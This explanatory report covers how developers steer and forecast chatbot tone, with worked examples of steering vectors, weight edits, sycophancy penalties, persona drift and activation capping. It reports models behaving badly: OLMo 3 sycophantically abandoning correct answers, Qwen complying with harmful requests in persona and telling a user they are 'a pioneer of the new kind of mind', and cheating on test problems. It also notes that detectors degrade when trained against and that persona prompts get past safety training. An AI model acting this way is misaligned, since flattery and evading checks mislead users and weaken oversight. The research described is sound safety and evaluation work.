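A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a high-dimensional space. If the points for warm replies tend to lie to one side of the points for cold replies, the direction from the cold group to the warm group represents warmth. Only someone who runs the model can read or change these numbers. An insurer that rents a commercial model over the internet receives only text, so to adjust tone this way it would need to run an open model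 on its own servers.

### Making a steering vector

To make a steering vector for warmth, a researcher has the model answer the same questions under two system prompts, one asking for warm replies and one for cold replies. The researcher records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

v = (mean activation for warm replies) − (mean activation for cold replies).

The subtraction cancels what the two groups share, such as the language and the subject, and leaves every difference between them. If the warm replies are also longer, part of v will represent length.

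Software can do most of this work. According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of Anthropic's *Persona vectors* paper, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet only a trait's name and description. Claude wrote the opposing system prompts and 40 neutral questions, and the model being studied answered each question 10 times under each prompt. Some responses are unusable, so in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) kept only those that a model judge found coherent and true to the intended trait.

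Suppose activations had only two numbers. If the warm replies average (5, 6) and the cold ones (2, 2), then v = (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit direction v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). To make a reply warmer, the software adds this direction at a chosen strength s to each activation h as the model writes:

h′ = h + s v̂.

With s = 2, the activation (3, 1) becomes (4.2, 2.6). To remove warmth instead, the software first measures how far the activation extends along v̂, then subtracts that much:

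h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂.

The activation (3, 1) has an extent of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 along the trait direction v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no extent along v̂ because 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0. This operation, called projection, removes however much of the trait is present in each token's activation, while addition changes every token's activation by the same amount.

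A strength of 2 can be a large change in one model or layer and a small one in another, because the size of activations varies widely. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore set the strength as a fraction of the average length of an activation. If that length is 50, a fraction of 0.1 adds a vector of length 5. They still had to choose the fraction by checking that the output stayed coherent.

### Editing chat style with a single direction

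The insurer could also build the direction into the model permanently. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, did this by changing the parameters that determine what each layer adds to the activations. If W is one of these tables of parameters, the edited version is

W′ = W + α v̂ v̂ᵀ W,

where α sets the strength. The edit multiplies the part of the layer's output that lies along v̂ by 1 + α and leaves the rest alone. If a layer outputs (3, 1) and α is 1.2, the extent along (0.6, 0.8) grows from 2.6 to 5.72. With a minus sign in place of the plus, an α of 1 removes it completely. The edit amplifies whatever the layer already produces, so output that points away from the style grows too.

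Xu and Sheng made directions for eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, poetic, rap, Chinese and French. For each, they compared activations on 10,000 harmless instructions with and without a system prompt describing the style. They then had GPT-4o judge the edited models' answers to 320 other prompts. These are the averages across the eight styles for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Answers judged to be in the style | Quality out of 10 |
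|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 7.89 |
| System prompt | 99% | 7.62 |
| DPO on 10,000 examples per style | 82% | 7.71 |
| Edit, α = 1.0 | 45% | 5.23 |
| Edit, α tuned for each style | 95% | 7.13 |
| Tuned edit, then DPO | 96% | 7.95 |

In the paper's figures, the system prompt produced higher adherence to style than the edit, and better answers, although the paper's text describes the edit's adherence as substantially higher. The edit produced higher adherence than DPO but somewhat lower quality.

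Even the 95 per cent figure may overstate the method's success. The judge was to answer "no" only if a response clearly lacked the style, so a response with only a faint trace of it could pass. The samples in the paper are uneven. The prompt used to produce the concise direction set a 50-word limit, but the sample answer in that style has 73 words. A single direction can make answers shorter in general, but it has no obvious way to encode a word limit. The rap sample repeats the phrase "mic's best friend" six times in a few lines.

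The strength of the edit, α, needs careful tuning. The best values fell between 1.1 and 1.4, and at 1.0 the model used the style less than half as often. Too strong an edit makes text incoherent, as expected, but a slightly weak one also lowered quality by more than 2.6 points compared with no edit. This is odd, because a weaker edit should leave the model closer to its original state. Xu and Sheng conclude that scaling matters, but that doesn't explain the drop. A developer who planned to offer "a little warmer" as a setting would have to test every strength available to users.

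Editing the models mostly preserved their general ability. Across seven standard tests, scores for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B fell by about 1.2 points or less, except on TruthfulQA, where both lost about 3.4. Xu and Sheng suspect that the edited models assert unverified claims more readily. They report that quality usually fell by less than half a point on 14 models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters.

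The edited style also often disappeared when a user made a harmful request, and the model gave a short standard refusal instead. Xu and Sheng think the direction for refusal overwhelms the one for style. The character-trained models of Maiya and colleagues could stay in style while refusing. If an insurer's chatbot were warm until it had to decline a request and then turned curt, its tone would change at an especially bad moment.

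Narrow personas also failed. An attempt to make the model act as a botanist specialising in subtropical orchids produced inconsistent replies that lacked the expertise a prompt brought out. This fits how the method works, since the edit strengthens a general pattern the model already has, while a prompt can supply specific details.

Xu and Sheng found that editing the model had a clearer advantage over prompts in long conversations, but their test almost guaranteed this result. They limited the model to 8,192 tokens and deleted the oldest text when the conversation exceeded that limit. At about the 36th turn this deleted the system prompt, and the prompted model lost its style. The edited model kept its style in over 98 per cent of replies. Always keeping the system prompt and deleting old messages instead would avoid this failure without editing the model.

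### Combining several tones

Most developers want more than one quality at a time, but adding directions together can weaken the effect of each. Suppose the friendly direction is (1, 0) and the formal one is (−0.6, 0.8), which point partly in opposite directions because formal replies tend to be less friendly. Adding both at full strength gives (0.4, 0.8), which extends only 0.4 along each direction instead of 1. The developer could double the strength to compensate, but that pushes the activations further from their normal range and risks incoherent text.

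In Xu and Sheng's test of mixed styles, addition worked well. The judge found both styles in 95 per cent of answers from a model edited to be pessimistic and poetic, and in 92 per cent from one edited to combine emoji and poetry, compared with 75 per cent for a system prompt asking for a mixture. This is the one comparison in which the edit clearly beat prompting. However, poetry and pessimism are easy to combine, and Xu and Sheng don't say which mixture the prompt asked for.

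Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) had less success in *Beyond Linear Steering*, where they combined two or three tones by averaging their vectors. They tested six conversational tones on three small models. Averaging dilutes each tone. If three vectors are at right angles, for example, each gets a third of its usual strength. For one of the models, Llama 3.2 3B, the average of three tone vectors did worse than no steering.

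Their alternative replaces the fixed vectors with a small classifier that estimates from the activations which tones are present. As the model writes, the software calculates which change to the current activations would most raise the classifier's scores for the wanted tones, and makes that change, so the adjustment can differ from one sentence to the next. This method beat averaging on all three models. The researchers measured this mainly with another classifier of the same design, trained on separate data, so they also checked 15 of the largest differences with a model judge that read the text. The judge agreed in 10 cases, which is moderate support.

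Both methods needed a separate strength for every combination of tones, so a developer who adds a tone to an existing mixture can't assume that the old strength still works. Six tones allow 41 combinations of up to three. The researchers found each strength through 12 rounds of trial, raising it when a judge found the output coherent and lowering it when the judge didn't. The choice of model also matters, since steering worked poorly on Qwen in the character-training tests.

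### Adjusting word probabilities

Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, tried a simpler approach that leaves the activations alone and adjusts the score of each possible next token. He counted how often each token followed the one or two before it in a body of text, and how common it was overall. While a small model, TinyLlama 1.1B, was writing, his software changed the score z of each token i to

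z′ᵢ = zᵢ + λ Σₙ wₙ log Pₙ(i | context).

Pₙ is the token's probability according to the counts for sequences of n tokens, wₙ gives longer sequences more weight, and λ sets the strength from 0 to 1. Ahmed tested the method with *Don Quixote*, news headlines and scientific abstracts.

He measured style by perplexity, which is how surprising a text is given the word counts. A perplexity of 1,000 means that each token is as hard to guess as a random pick from 1,000 equally likely ones, so a lower figure means a closer match. The only setting that improved the match was λ = 0.1 for *Don Quixote*, which lowered perplexity by 24.7 per cent, from 4,751 to 3,578. Telling the model to write in the style of Cervantes lowered it by 76.7 per cent. With headlines and abstracts, every strength above zero made the match worse, while fine-tuning on the headlines improved it by 93.3 per cent. At high strengths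 the model often wrote incoherent text or got stuck repeating itself.

Ahmed attributes the failure to the method's fragility, but the formula suggests a more specific cause. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the formula can't raise a token's score, and the software applies it only to tokens that appear in its tables for the current context. At λ = 1 and a weight of 0.6, a token that follows the context half the time in *Don Quixote* loses about 0.4 points, one that follows it once in 1,000 times loses 4.1, and one that never follows it loses nothing. The method therefore favours words that Cervantes' translator didn't use in that context. This would explain why the model used less of the target vocabulary as the strength rose. With the headlines, the share of its tokens that were among the 5,000 most common in the source fell from 83 to 45 per cent. A version that also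 penalised unseen tokens might do better, so the experiment is weaker evidence about word statistics in general than the paper's title suggests.

### Forecasting a change in tone from the training data

The directions used to steer an existing model can also help a developer predict the effects of training. The *Persona vectors* paper is the most direct test so far of whether developers can predict these effects.

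The method compares each training response with what the model would have written by itself. The researchers gave the untrained model the prompts from a fine-tuning dataset and collected its answers. They recorded the activations for those answers and for the dataset's own responses, then measured how far the difference pointed along the trait direction. As a formula,

forecast shift = mean of (h_data − h_model) · v̂,

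where h_data is the activation for a response in the dataset and h_model is the activation for the model's own answer to the same prompt.

Suppose the insurer wants to fine-tune a chatbot on old letters and has found that (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for formality. The chatbot's own answers average (3, 1), which is 2.6 along this direction. If the letters average (4, 2), they are at 4.0, and the forecast is a shift of 1.4 towards formality. If they average (3.5, 0), they are at 2.1, and the forecast is a shift of 0.5 away from formality. The letters have to be compared with the chatbot's own answers because letters that look formal to a reader may still be less formal than those answers, and would then make the chatbot more casual.

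Across eight fine-tuning datasets, the further the data pointed along a trait's direction, the more the trained model showed that trait. Before paying for training, the insurer could therefore compare sets of letters or find the individual letters that would contribute most to an unwanted shift.

This does predict the shift in advance, though the conditions were favourable. The two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, were small, and traits such as evil are easier to recognise than the difference between "slightly warm" and "warm". The insurer also can't tell from a forecast shift of 1.4 how formal the replies will sound. To predict that, it would first have to train several models and compare their forecasts with the results.

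The method also needs a set of target responses to examine. Supervised fine-tuning starts with one, but in reinforcement learning, to which OpenAI traced its models' goblin metaphors, most of the responses are generated during training. A developer could check samples of the model's high-scoring responses during training, which would give early warning of a change in tone but wouldn't predict it before training began.

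When the forecast shows that fine-tuning will strengthen an unwanted trait, a developer can counter it during training. Subtracting the trait's direction from the finished model reduced the trait but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Adding the direction during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards also kept the trait down, without lowering the score. Adding the unwanted trait during training follows the same logic as inoculation prompting, with a vector in place of the instruction.

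### How early the directions form

A forecast would be less useful if trait directions changed completely from one stage of training to the next. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for the directions of four traits in 17 saved copies from the pre-training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. The traits were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor, of which the last two are closest to tone.

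Usable directions appeared after only 0.22 per cent of pre-training. These early directions still strengthened the traits when the researchers added them to the finished chatbot, which had since been through the rest of pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. A similar experiment on another open model, Apertus 8B, gave broadly the same results.

The directions changed during pre-training. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles, the cosine similarity between the earliest usable directions and the final ones was about 0.3, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. Directions this different can still strengthen the same trait, which suggests that steering doesn't need a precise direction. This helps developers who want to reuse a vector on a later version of a model, but it also suggests that the method is better at broad changes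 than at fine ones.

The steering effect of the evil direction levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, but humour developed much more slowly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that humour requires language skills the model was still acquiring. In later training, supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impolite direction, probably because the example responses used in that stage are polite. The effects of the evil and sycophantic directions did not fall until the DPO stage. A developer who checks tone only at the end of training would not know which stage changed it.

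### When the data shows no sign of the trait

All of these forecasts require someone to name a trait first. The insurer could measure formality in its letters and still not foresee the word "heretofore". Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has tried to remove this requirement with a method it calls predictive data debugging. In September 2026, Ai2, the research institute that makes OLMo, published an account of how Goodfire searched the pairs of preferred and rejected responses used to train OLMo 3 for behaviour that training would strengthen or suppress.

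One finding was that training would make OLMo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. This is encouraging because the change, like the goblin problem, is harmless, specific and hard to imagine in advance, so nobody would have written a test for it. However, one success doesn't show how often such predictions come true or how many changes the method misses.

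A search of the data can miss a lot, as sycophancy in the same model shows. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Goodfire, November 2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues studied why OLMo 3 became more sycophantic during DPO. They measured how often the model abandoned its answer to a multiple-choice question when the user replied with something like "That's incorrect. Acknowledge the mistake."

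A model judge flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the training responses as sycophantic, and more of the flagged responses were rejected than preferred. On that evidence, training should have made the model slightly less sycophantic. The researchers also made a sycophancy direction, but the tokens that matched it most strongly looked much like those that matched random directions. Removing the 30,000 pairs they selected using this direction reduced sycophancy only a little.

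The likely cause is a difference between the two models that wrote most of the responses. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred ones, is more than ten times as sycophantic as the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. DPO could therefore train OLMo to resemble the larger model in ways that aren't visible in any single response.

This limits forecasts from data but doesn't rule them out. Removing individual pairs works only if some pairs carry much more of the trait than others. The *Persona vectors* method calculates an average, which could still show a slight tilt spread across the whole dataset. The sycophancy in OLMo 3 would be a good test of that method. The insurer should check which model wrote its training examples, since reading them may not reveal the habits they pass on.

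### Using internal signals during training

Since cleaning the data barely helped, Fel and colleagues changed what the model could learn from it. They added a penalty whenever the margin between the preferred and rejected responses depended on the sycophancy direction:

penalty = λ × [ (g · v̂)(h · v̂) ]².

Here h is the activation, and g · v̂ is the rate at which the margin changes as the activation moves along the sycophancy direction. Suppose the activation extends 2.6 along that direction and each unit raises the margin by 0.5. The product is 1.3, its square is 1.69, and a λ of 0.5 adds about 0.85 to the loss. If the margin doesn't depend on the direction, the penalty is zero, however strongly the activations represent sycophancy. The model can thus still recognise that a user is pressing for agreement, but it learns less from responses that are preferred because they agree.

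This kept sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B close to its level before DPO, while the average score on six ability tests rose nearly as much as with ordinary DPO. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with λ between 0.1 and 1. Adding the direction during training, as in *Persona vectors*, gave moderate results. Filtering the data, inoculation prompting and adjusting the reward for individual examples did no better than training more gently, because they reduced sycophancy only by reducing everything else the model learned.

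In earlier work, Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman penalised sycophancy using a linear probe, a simple detector that reads one direction in a model's activations (CHAI, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, 2024). Goodfire has also used such detectors to lower the reward for responses that trigger them. This greatly reduced cheating on test problems, where the detector had something definite to find. Sycophancy in OLMo 3 had no such visible sign in the individual examples, which may be why adjusting rewards failed there.

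It is less clear whether the penalty can control tone. The test counted answers that the model abandoned under pressure, which measures content. A model could keep every correct answer and still flatter users about their objections. For warmth or formality, a developer would need to make a new direction and check both the tone and the accuracy of the replies.

The models were also small, roughly 1/300th the size of leading ones, according to Booth's TIME report, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Naomi Saphra of Boston University, who studies the inner workings of language models, said in the report that the work could be a breakthrough, but that its practical value depends partly on whether the gains justify the human effort of finding and interpreting the right patterns.

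Training against a direction can also make it a worse detector. The model can reduce the penalty by representing sycophancy in a slightly different direction, which the original detector picks up less reliably. In Fel and colleagues' experiment, the chance that the detector ranked a sycophantic example above an ordinary one fell from 98 to 93 per cent during training. A new detector fitted to the trained model separated the two kinds of example perfectly. An insurer that used this method against chattiness would therefore need to fit a new detector after training and also count the words in actual replies.

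## How tone varies across prompts and long conversations

Most chatbots write in a style distinctive enough for software to recognise. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected 11,000 responses from each of five 2024 models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on most of the responses and used it to identify which model wrote each of the rest. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

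### A recognisable style

To find out what gives a model away, the researchers altered the responses and trained a new classifier on each altered set:

| What the classifier saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Another model's translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Another model's paraphrase | 91.4% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
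| Another model's one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Much of the style is therefore in the word choice. GPT-4o, for example, favoured "certainly" and "overall", and Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". But the classifier still did well after paraphrasing replaced many of those words, so the models must also differ in what they include.

Instructions didn't hide the style either. When the prompt asked four small open models for plain text without formatting, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3 to 91.4 per cent. Temperature had little effect on style. A classifier picked the correct temperature out of five for 37.9 per cent of responses, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

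A model can have a recognisable style without a consistent tone. It could be warm to one customer and curt to another and still begin both replies with "Certainly". A developer who trains a model on another model's writing can also pass on that model's habits without choosing any of them. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same set of ChatGPT conversations, after which the classifier distinguished them with only 59.8 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. They also trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and the classifier distinguished these copies with 98.9 per cent accuracy.

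### How narrow the answers are

Models also tend to repeat themselves when a request has many good answers. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 responses to each. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity in meaning above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Different models also gave similar responses. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

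Two answers to the same request will always have something in common, though, because they are about the same thing. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that between 20 and 32 per cent of response pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so the models' answers still show some narrowing, but a score of 0.8 is weaker evidence of repetition than it seems. Neither team collected answers from people, so we can't tell from these studies whether a group of human writers would be any more varied.

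Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The models compared time to a river in 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses, and to things such as pickpockets, glaciers and candles in the rest. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested. The researchers found that prompting increased variety, since a prompt can draw out more of the alternatives that the models already produce occasionally.

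In a study of about 350,000 personal stories about relationships, the researcher Kim found that a tuned language model's expressive range was about 1.7 times narrower than the human writers', according to PsyPost's *A new study mapped 350000 relationship stories and found a communication style*. Kim tested only one model on one kind of writing, so the figure may not apply to other models or genres.

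### How the question changes the reply

The subject of a question has a large effect on a reply's vocabulary. William Kouns, an independent researcher, measured this in *Words matter* (2026), a study in the journal Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence. He sent five questions to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 30 times each, with no system prompt or earlier conversation. A program looked up the words of each reply in a list of 1,897 analytical, emotional and practical words and calculated each category's share of the matches. Kouns then repeated the test with an instruction to be purely analytical and with one to be warm. These are the average shares of emotional words:

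| Subject of the question | "Analytical" instruction | No instruction | "Warm" instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logical paradox | 7% | 7% | 35% |
| Rural healthcare | 11% | 14% | 37% |
| Leaving a stable job | 22% | 30% | 50% |
| What it is like to be the model | 17% | 39% | 58% |
| How grief changes a person | 38% | 62% | 64% |

Without an instruction, the question reportedly explained 94 to 95 per cent of the variation in each category. The statistic is a partial eta-squared,

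η² = S_question / (S_question + S_residual),

where S_question is the variation between questions and S_residual is the variation among one model's repeated replies to one question. It leaves out differences between models. The same calculation for the choice of model gives about 18 per cent for emotional words.

Kouns picked the five questions to cover the whole range of possible mixtures, which almost guaranteed a high figure. Five questions about insurance claims would probably give a much lower one. He also worded the grief question four ways, and the share of emotional words ranged only from 53 to 64 per cent, compared with 7 to 62 per cent across the original five questions.

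A word list also can't separate tone from subject. An answer about grief has to mention sadness and loss, however clinical it sounds. The analytical answers about grief scored as more emotional than the warm answers about a paradox (38 against 35 per cent). The list ignores word order, so "I'm sorry" and "I'm not sorry" would score the same, and it matched only a quarter of the words in a set of 1,400 responses. The shares correlated as expected with older word lists that people had rated, but Kouns had not yet had people check his own categories.

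In the table, the effect of an instruction varied with the prompt. The same request for warmth produced between 35 and 64 per cent emotional words. The analytical instruction produced 34 per cent for the general question about grief but 14 per cent for "She's gone. You're sitting in the empty house tonight. Talk to me." An insurer that tests an instruction only on general questions could miss how cold the chatbot sounds when someone writes about a loss directly.

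### How the user's tone changes the reply

A user's own tone can affect both the accuracy and the length of an answer. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, put seven kinds of opening, from flattery to threats, before 570 multiple-choice questions. They ran the test ten times on each of four models, which had to answer with a single letter. In a follow-up, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), Kumar and Dobariya told the models to reason step by step and counted the tokens they wrote. The ranges below run from the lowest of the seven tones to the highest:

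| Model | Accuracy, letter only | Accuracy, with reasoning | Average tokens, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79–81% | 88–89% | 223 (rude) to 291 (flattering) |
| GPT-5 nano | 71–82% | 86–87% | 1,199 (rude) to 1,379 (very polite) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89–91% | 88–90% | 725 (rude) to 942 (threatening) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 61–73% | 85–88% | 1,222 (neutral) to 2,195 (polite) |

No tone worked best for every model. When the models answered with a letter, threats cut GPT-5 nano's accuracy by 11 percentage points compared with a neutral opening but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1.3 points, or seven to eight questions. That small gain was repeatable over ten runs on these questions, but it might not appear on others. An earlier gap between tones shrank when the same researchers retested GPT-4o. In 2025, they reported that it scored 84.8 per cent on 50 questions with very rude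 prompts and 80.8 with very polite ones. When they repeated the test in February 2026, the scores were 82.6 and 82.2.

The differences in length are larger, but tone may not be the cause. The rude opening told the model not to "give any extra text", and the neutral one asked for a single letter. The polite opening asked it to consider the question "carefully". These are instructions about length and effort, so a model that wrote less after the rude opening may have been following them. A fairer test would use insults and courtesies that contain no instructions.

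Neither study measured the tone of the replies, so an insurer would still have to check whether its chatbot becomes curt with rude customers. The insurer could send the same claim question with either a polite or an insulting opening, then have people rate the tone of the replies without seeing which opening was used.

### Equivalent wordings and the scoring problem

Two customers can also ask the same thing in the same tone but in different words. Kumar and Dobariya review earlier research on wording, including a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which small changes to format and wording altered accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some tests. In the same year, Mizrahi and colleagues found similar sensitivity in a wider range of models and concluded that testing with a single wording is unreliable.

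Some of this sensitivity may come from how researchers score the answers. A scoring program that checks for the letter B will mark a model wrong for writing out the correct option in words, and a small change in the prompt can make the model more likely to do so. A 2025 conference paper, *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, reports that accurate reasoning doesn't always go with an accurate final choice, so a score for the choice alone can be misleading. It also reports that wording affects performance.

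The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fit the objection. The gap between its best and worst tones was 12.5 points when it could answer only with a letter and 3 points when it reasoned first. But the openings also differed between the two studies, and reasoning may have made the model itself steadier, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from scoring.

Tone has no answer key, so its scores are harder to check. A model judge that sees both the question and the reply might rate the reply as warmer because the question was friendly. A developer can test for this by pairing the same reply with several wordings of a question. If the ratings change, the wording of the question is affecting them.

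Rewording a request doesn't always change the answer much. Jiang and colleagues found that paraphrases of an open-ended request still produced some identical phrases. Someone who wants a different style may need to describe that style rather than reword the request.

### Drift in long conversations

Instructions at the start of a conversation can lose influence as the text grows. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which models stuck to a persona from the system prompt much less closely after a few turns. Li and colleagues attributed this to the model's attention, which gives each earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1, so each new token reduces the weight left for the old ones. If a model weighted all tokens equally, a system prompt of 200 tokens would get half the weight in a text of 400 tokens and 2 per cent in one of 10,000.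 Real models weight tokens unequally, so a system prompt can keep more influence than this. A developer can also repeat an important instruction later in the conversation.

Lu and colleagues studied a different kind of drift, in which a model with no system prompt moves away from its default manner. They tested the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered questions while playing up to 275 characters, such as a jester, a ghost and a consultant, and answered the same questions as itself. The researchers then computed the direction from the in-character replies to the ordinary ones, using the same method as for a steering vector, and called it the Assistant Axis.

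To follow a conversation, the researchers averaged the activations over each reply and measured where the average fell on this axis. A high value means the model is close to its usual assistant manner. Traits such as "grounded" lie towards that end, and "dramatic" and "enigmatic" lie towards the other. When the researchers steered the models far from the assistant end, the models often wrote mystical, theatrical prose, so the axis partly reflects tone.

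Other language models simulated the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed near their default when helping with coding and writing, but drifted much further when the user discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own nature.

The user's latest message mattered most to where the model's next reply fell on the axis, explaining between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation. Practical requests kept a model near its default and could bring it back after it had drifted. In one conversation, the user had Qwen play a broker of inside information, and Qwen complied with harmful requests. The user then asked a series of ordinary how-to questions. Qwen returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

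Length alone therefore doesn't seem to cause this kind of drift. But users respond to what the model writes, so a conversation can escalate. In another example, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

Replies far from the assistant end of the axis were more often harmful. A model's position after one message had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with its rate of harmful answers to the next. But a kind reply to someone in distress may well differ from the average reply for good reasons, so a developer who monitors the axis would still need to read the conversations it flags.

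### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues reduced drift by setting a minimum position on the axis. They call this activation capping, although the limit works as a floor. If â is the axis scaled to a length of 1 and τ is the minimum, the software changes each activation h to

h′ = h − â × min(h · â − τ, 0).

Suppose â is (0.6, 0.8) and the minimum, τ, is 2. The activation (3, 1) extends 2.6 along the axis, which is above the minimum, so it stays the same. The activation (1, 0.5) extends only 1, so the software adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8) to give (1.6, 1.3), which extends exactly 2. An ordinary steering vector would have changed both activations.

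The researchers set the minimum near the typical value for ordinary replies and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. When prompts used a persona to get around the models' safety training, this reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent. It had little effect on four tests of ability, including one of emotional intelligence. The researchers had chosen the settings using these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller. They also replayed the conversation about consciousness with the same user messages and the minimum in place, and Qwen no longer encouraged the user's belief.

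Lu and colleagues didn't measure warmth, length or formality, so it's unclear how capping affects a tone that the developer has chosen. It could weaken a deliberately unusual style, because poets and jesters lie towards the end of the axis that capping blocks. That risk is smaller for an insurer that wants its chatbot to sound like an ordinary assistant, but the insurer would need to run its own model to use capping. The researchers also didn't test leading models, reasoning models or conversations with real users.

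### Memory between conversations

Starting a new conversation removes the old text and normally any drift in tone. Stored memory can carry some of that drift over, because the software adds saved facts and preferences to later conversations. For example, a customer whose house has burned down might ask an insurer's chatbot to be gentle. If the software saves this as a preference, the chatbot might still sound consoling when the customer asks about bicycle insurance six months later.

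Two customers with different stored memories can also get different tones for the same message, even if the system prompt is identical. Kouns and Lu and colleagues ran their tests without stored memories, so real users may see more variation than they measured. The insurer could check by sending the same questions with no memory, with a neutral one such as a postcode, and with one about the fire. Including the neutral memory would show whether any added text changes the tone or only emotional text does.

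### When variation is a fault

Much of the variation in tone between Kouns's questions comes from adapting to the subject and the reader, and an insurer should want to keep it. A good writer also discusses feelings in a letter of condolence but not in a note about a policy number, and uses simpler words for a reader who seems confused.

The variation is a fault when the reader's needs don't explain it. A good writer wouldn't make more factual errors because someone threatened her, as GPT-5 nano did, or forget halfway through a long exchange that her employer wants formal replies. She might become gentler as a reader grew more upset, but she wouldn't start agreeing with a false belief, as Qwen did.

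Too little variation can also be a fault. The linguists Tantucci and Sparvoli find that AI is very good at conventional phrases and familiar ways of showing interest, but seldom uses language specific to one exchange. An insurer's chatbot that sends "I'm so sorry to hear about your loss" to every customer after a fire is consistent, but a good claims handler would mention the piano that one of them had inherited. The insurer could test for this by giving its staff 20 customers' messages and the chatbot's replies in random order. If they can't match the replies to the messages, the chatbot is probably too uniform.

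## How tone changes when a model is updated or replaced

A chatbot's tone can change overnight for every customer when its supplier updates or replaces the model. The product often keeps the same name, so a company that uses it, such as an insurer, may first hear about the change from its customers.

### What can change under one name

The most thorough change is a new set of parameters (weights). On 10 February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to sound "more measured and grounded" without changing its name. Such an update usually contains several changes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the company tests many minor adjustments to training separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates the result. Two harmless adjustments could still interact. For example, one that shortens replies and another that removes caveats might together make a model curt.

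OpenAI can also rewrite the system prompt without changing the weights, as it did in January 2026 to make the same model more conversational. It can also change default settings. On 10 January it reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before answering, because users preferred faster replies. It accidentally reduced the "Extended" setting too, so people who had chosen Extended got less reasoning until OpenAI restored it on 4 February. OpenAI doesn't mention any effect on tone, but a model that reasons less may well write a different answer.

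One name can cover several models. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats in October 2026, subscribers to Plus and more expensive plans got a model called Sol, while users of the free and Go plans got Luna. ChatGPT can also switch models during a conversation. For example, it moved paying users to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini when they reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. From October 2025, it also sent conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant if the user had picked a model that doesn't reason, so someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth could lose it when they were most upset. OpenAI stopped most automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026 but kept it for safety.

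OpenAI's release notes don't list every small change to ChatGPT. The company also runs A/B tests, in which two groups of users get different versions at the same time, so ChatGPT may become chattier for one user but not for another.

### What a snapshot prevents

Developers who build on OpenAI's models through its API, the service that lets other software send requests to a model, can ask for a snapshot. This protects them from some of these changes:

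| Change | Does a snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|
| New weights | Yes, until the supplier withdraws the snapshot |
| New ChatGPT system prompt | It doesn't arise, because the developer's software sends its own |
| New default setting | Not reliably, so the developer should set the value in every request |
| Switching to another model | Yes, unless the developer's own software switches |

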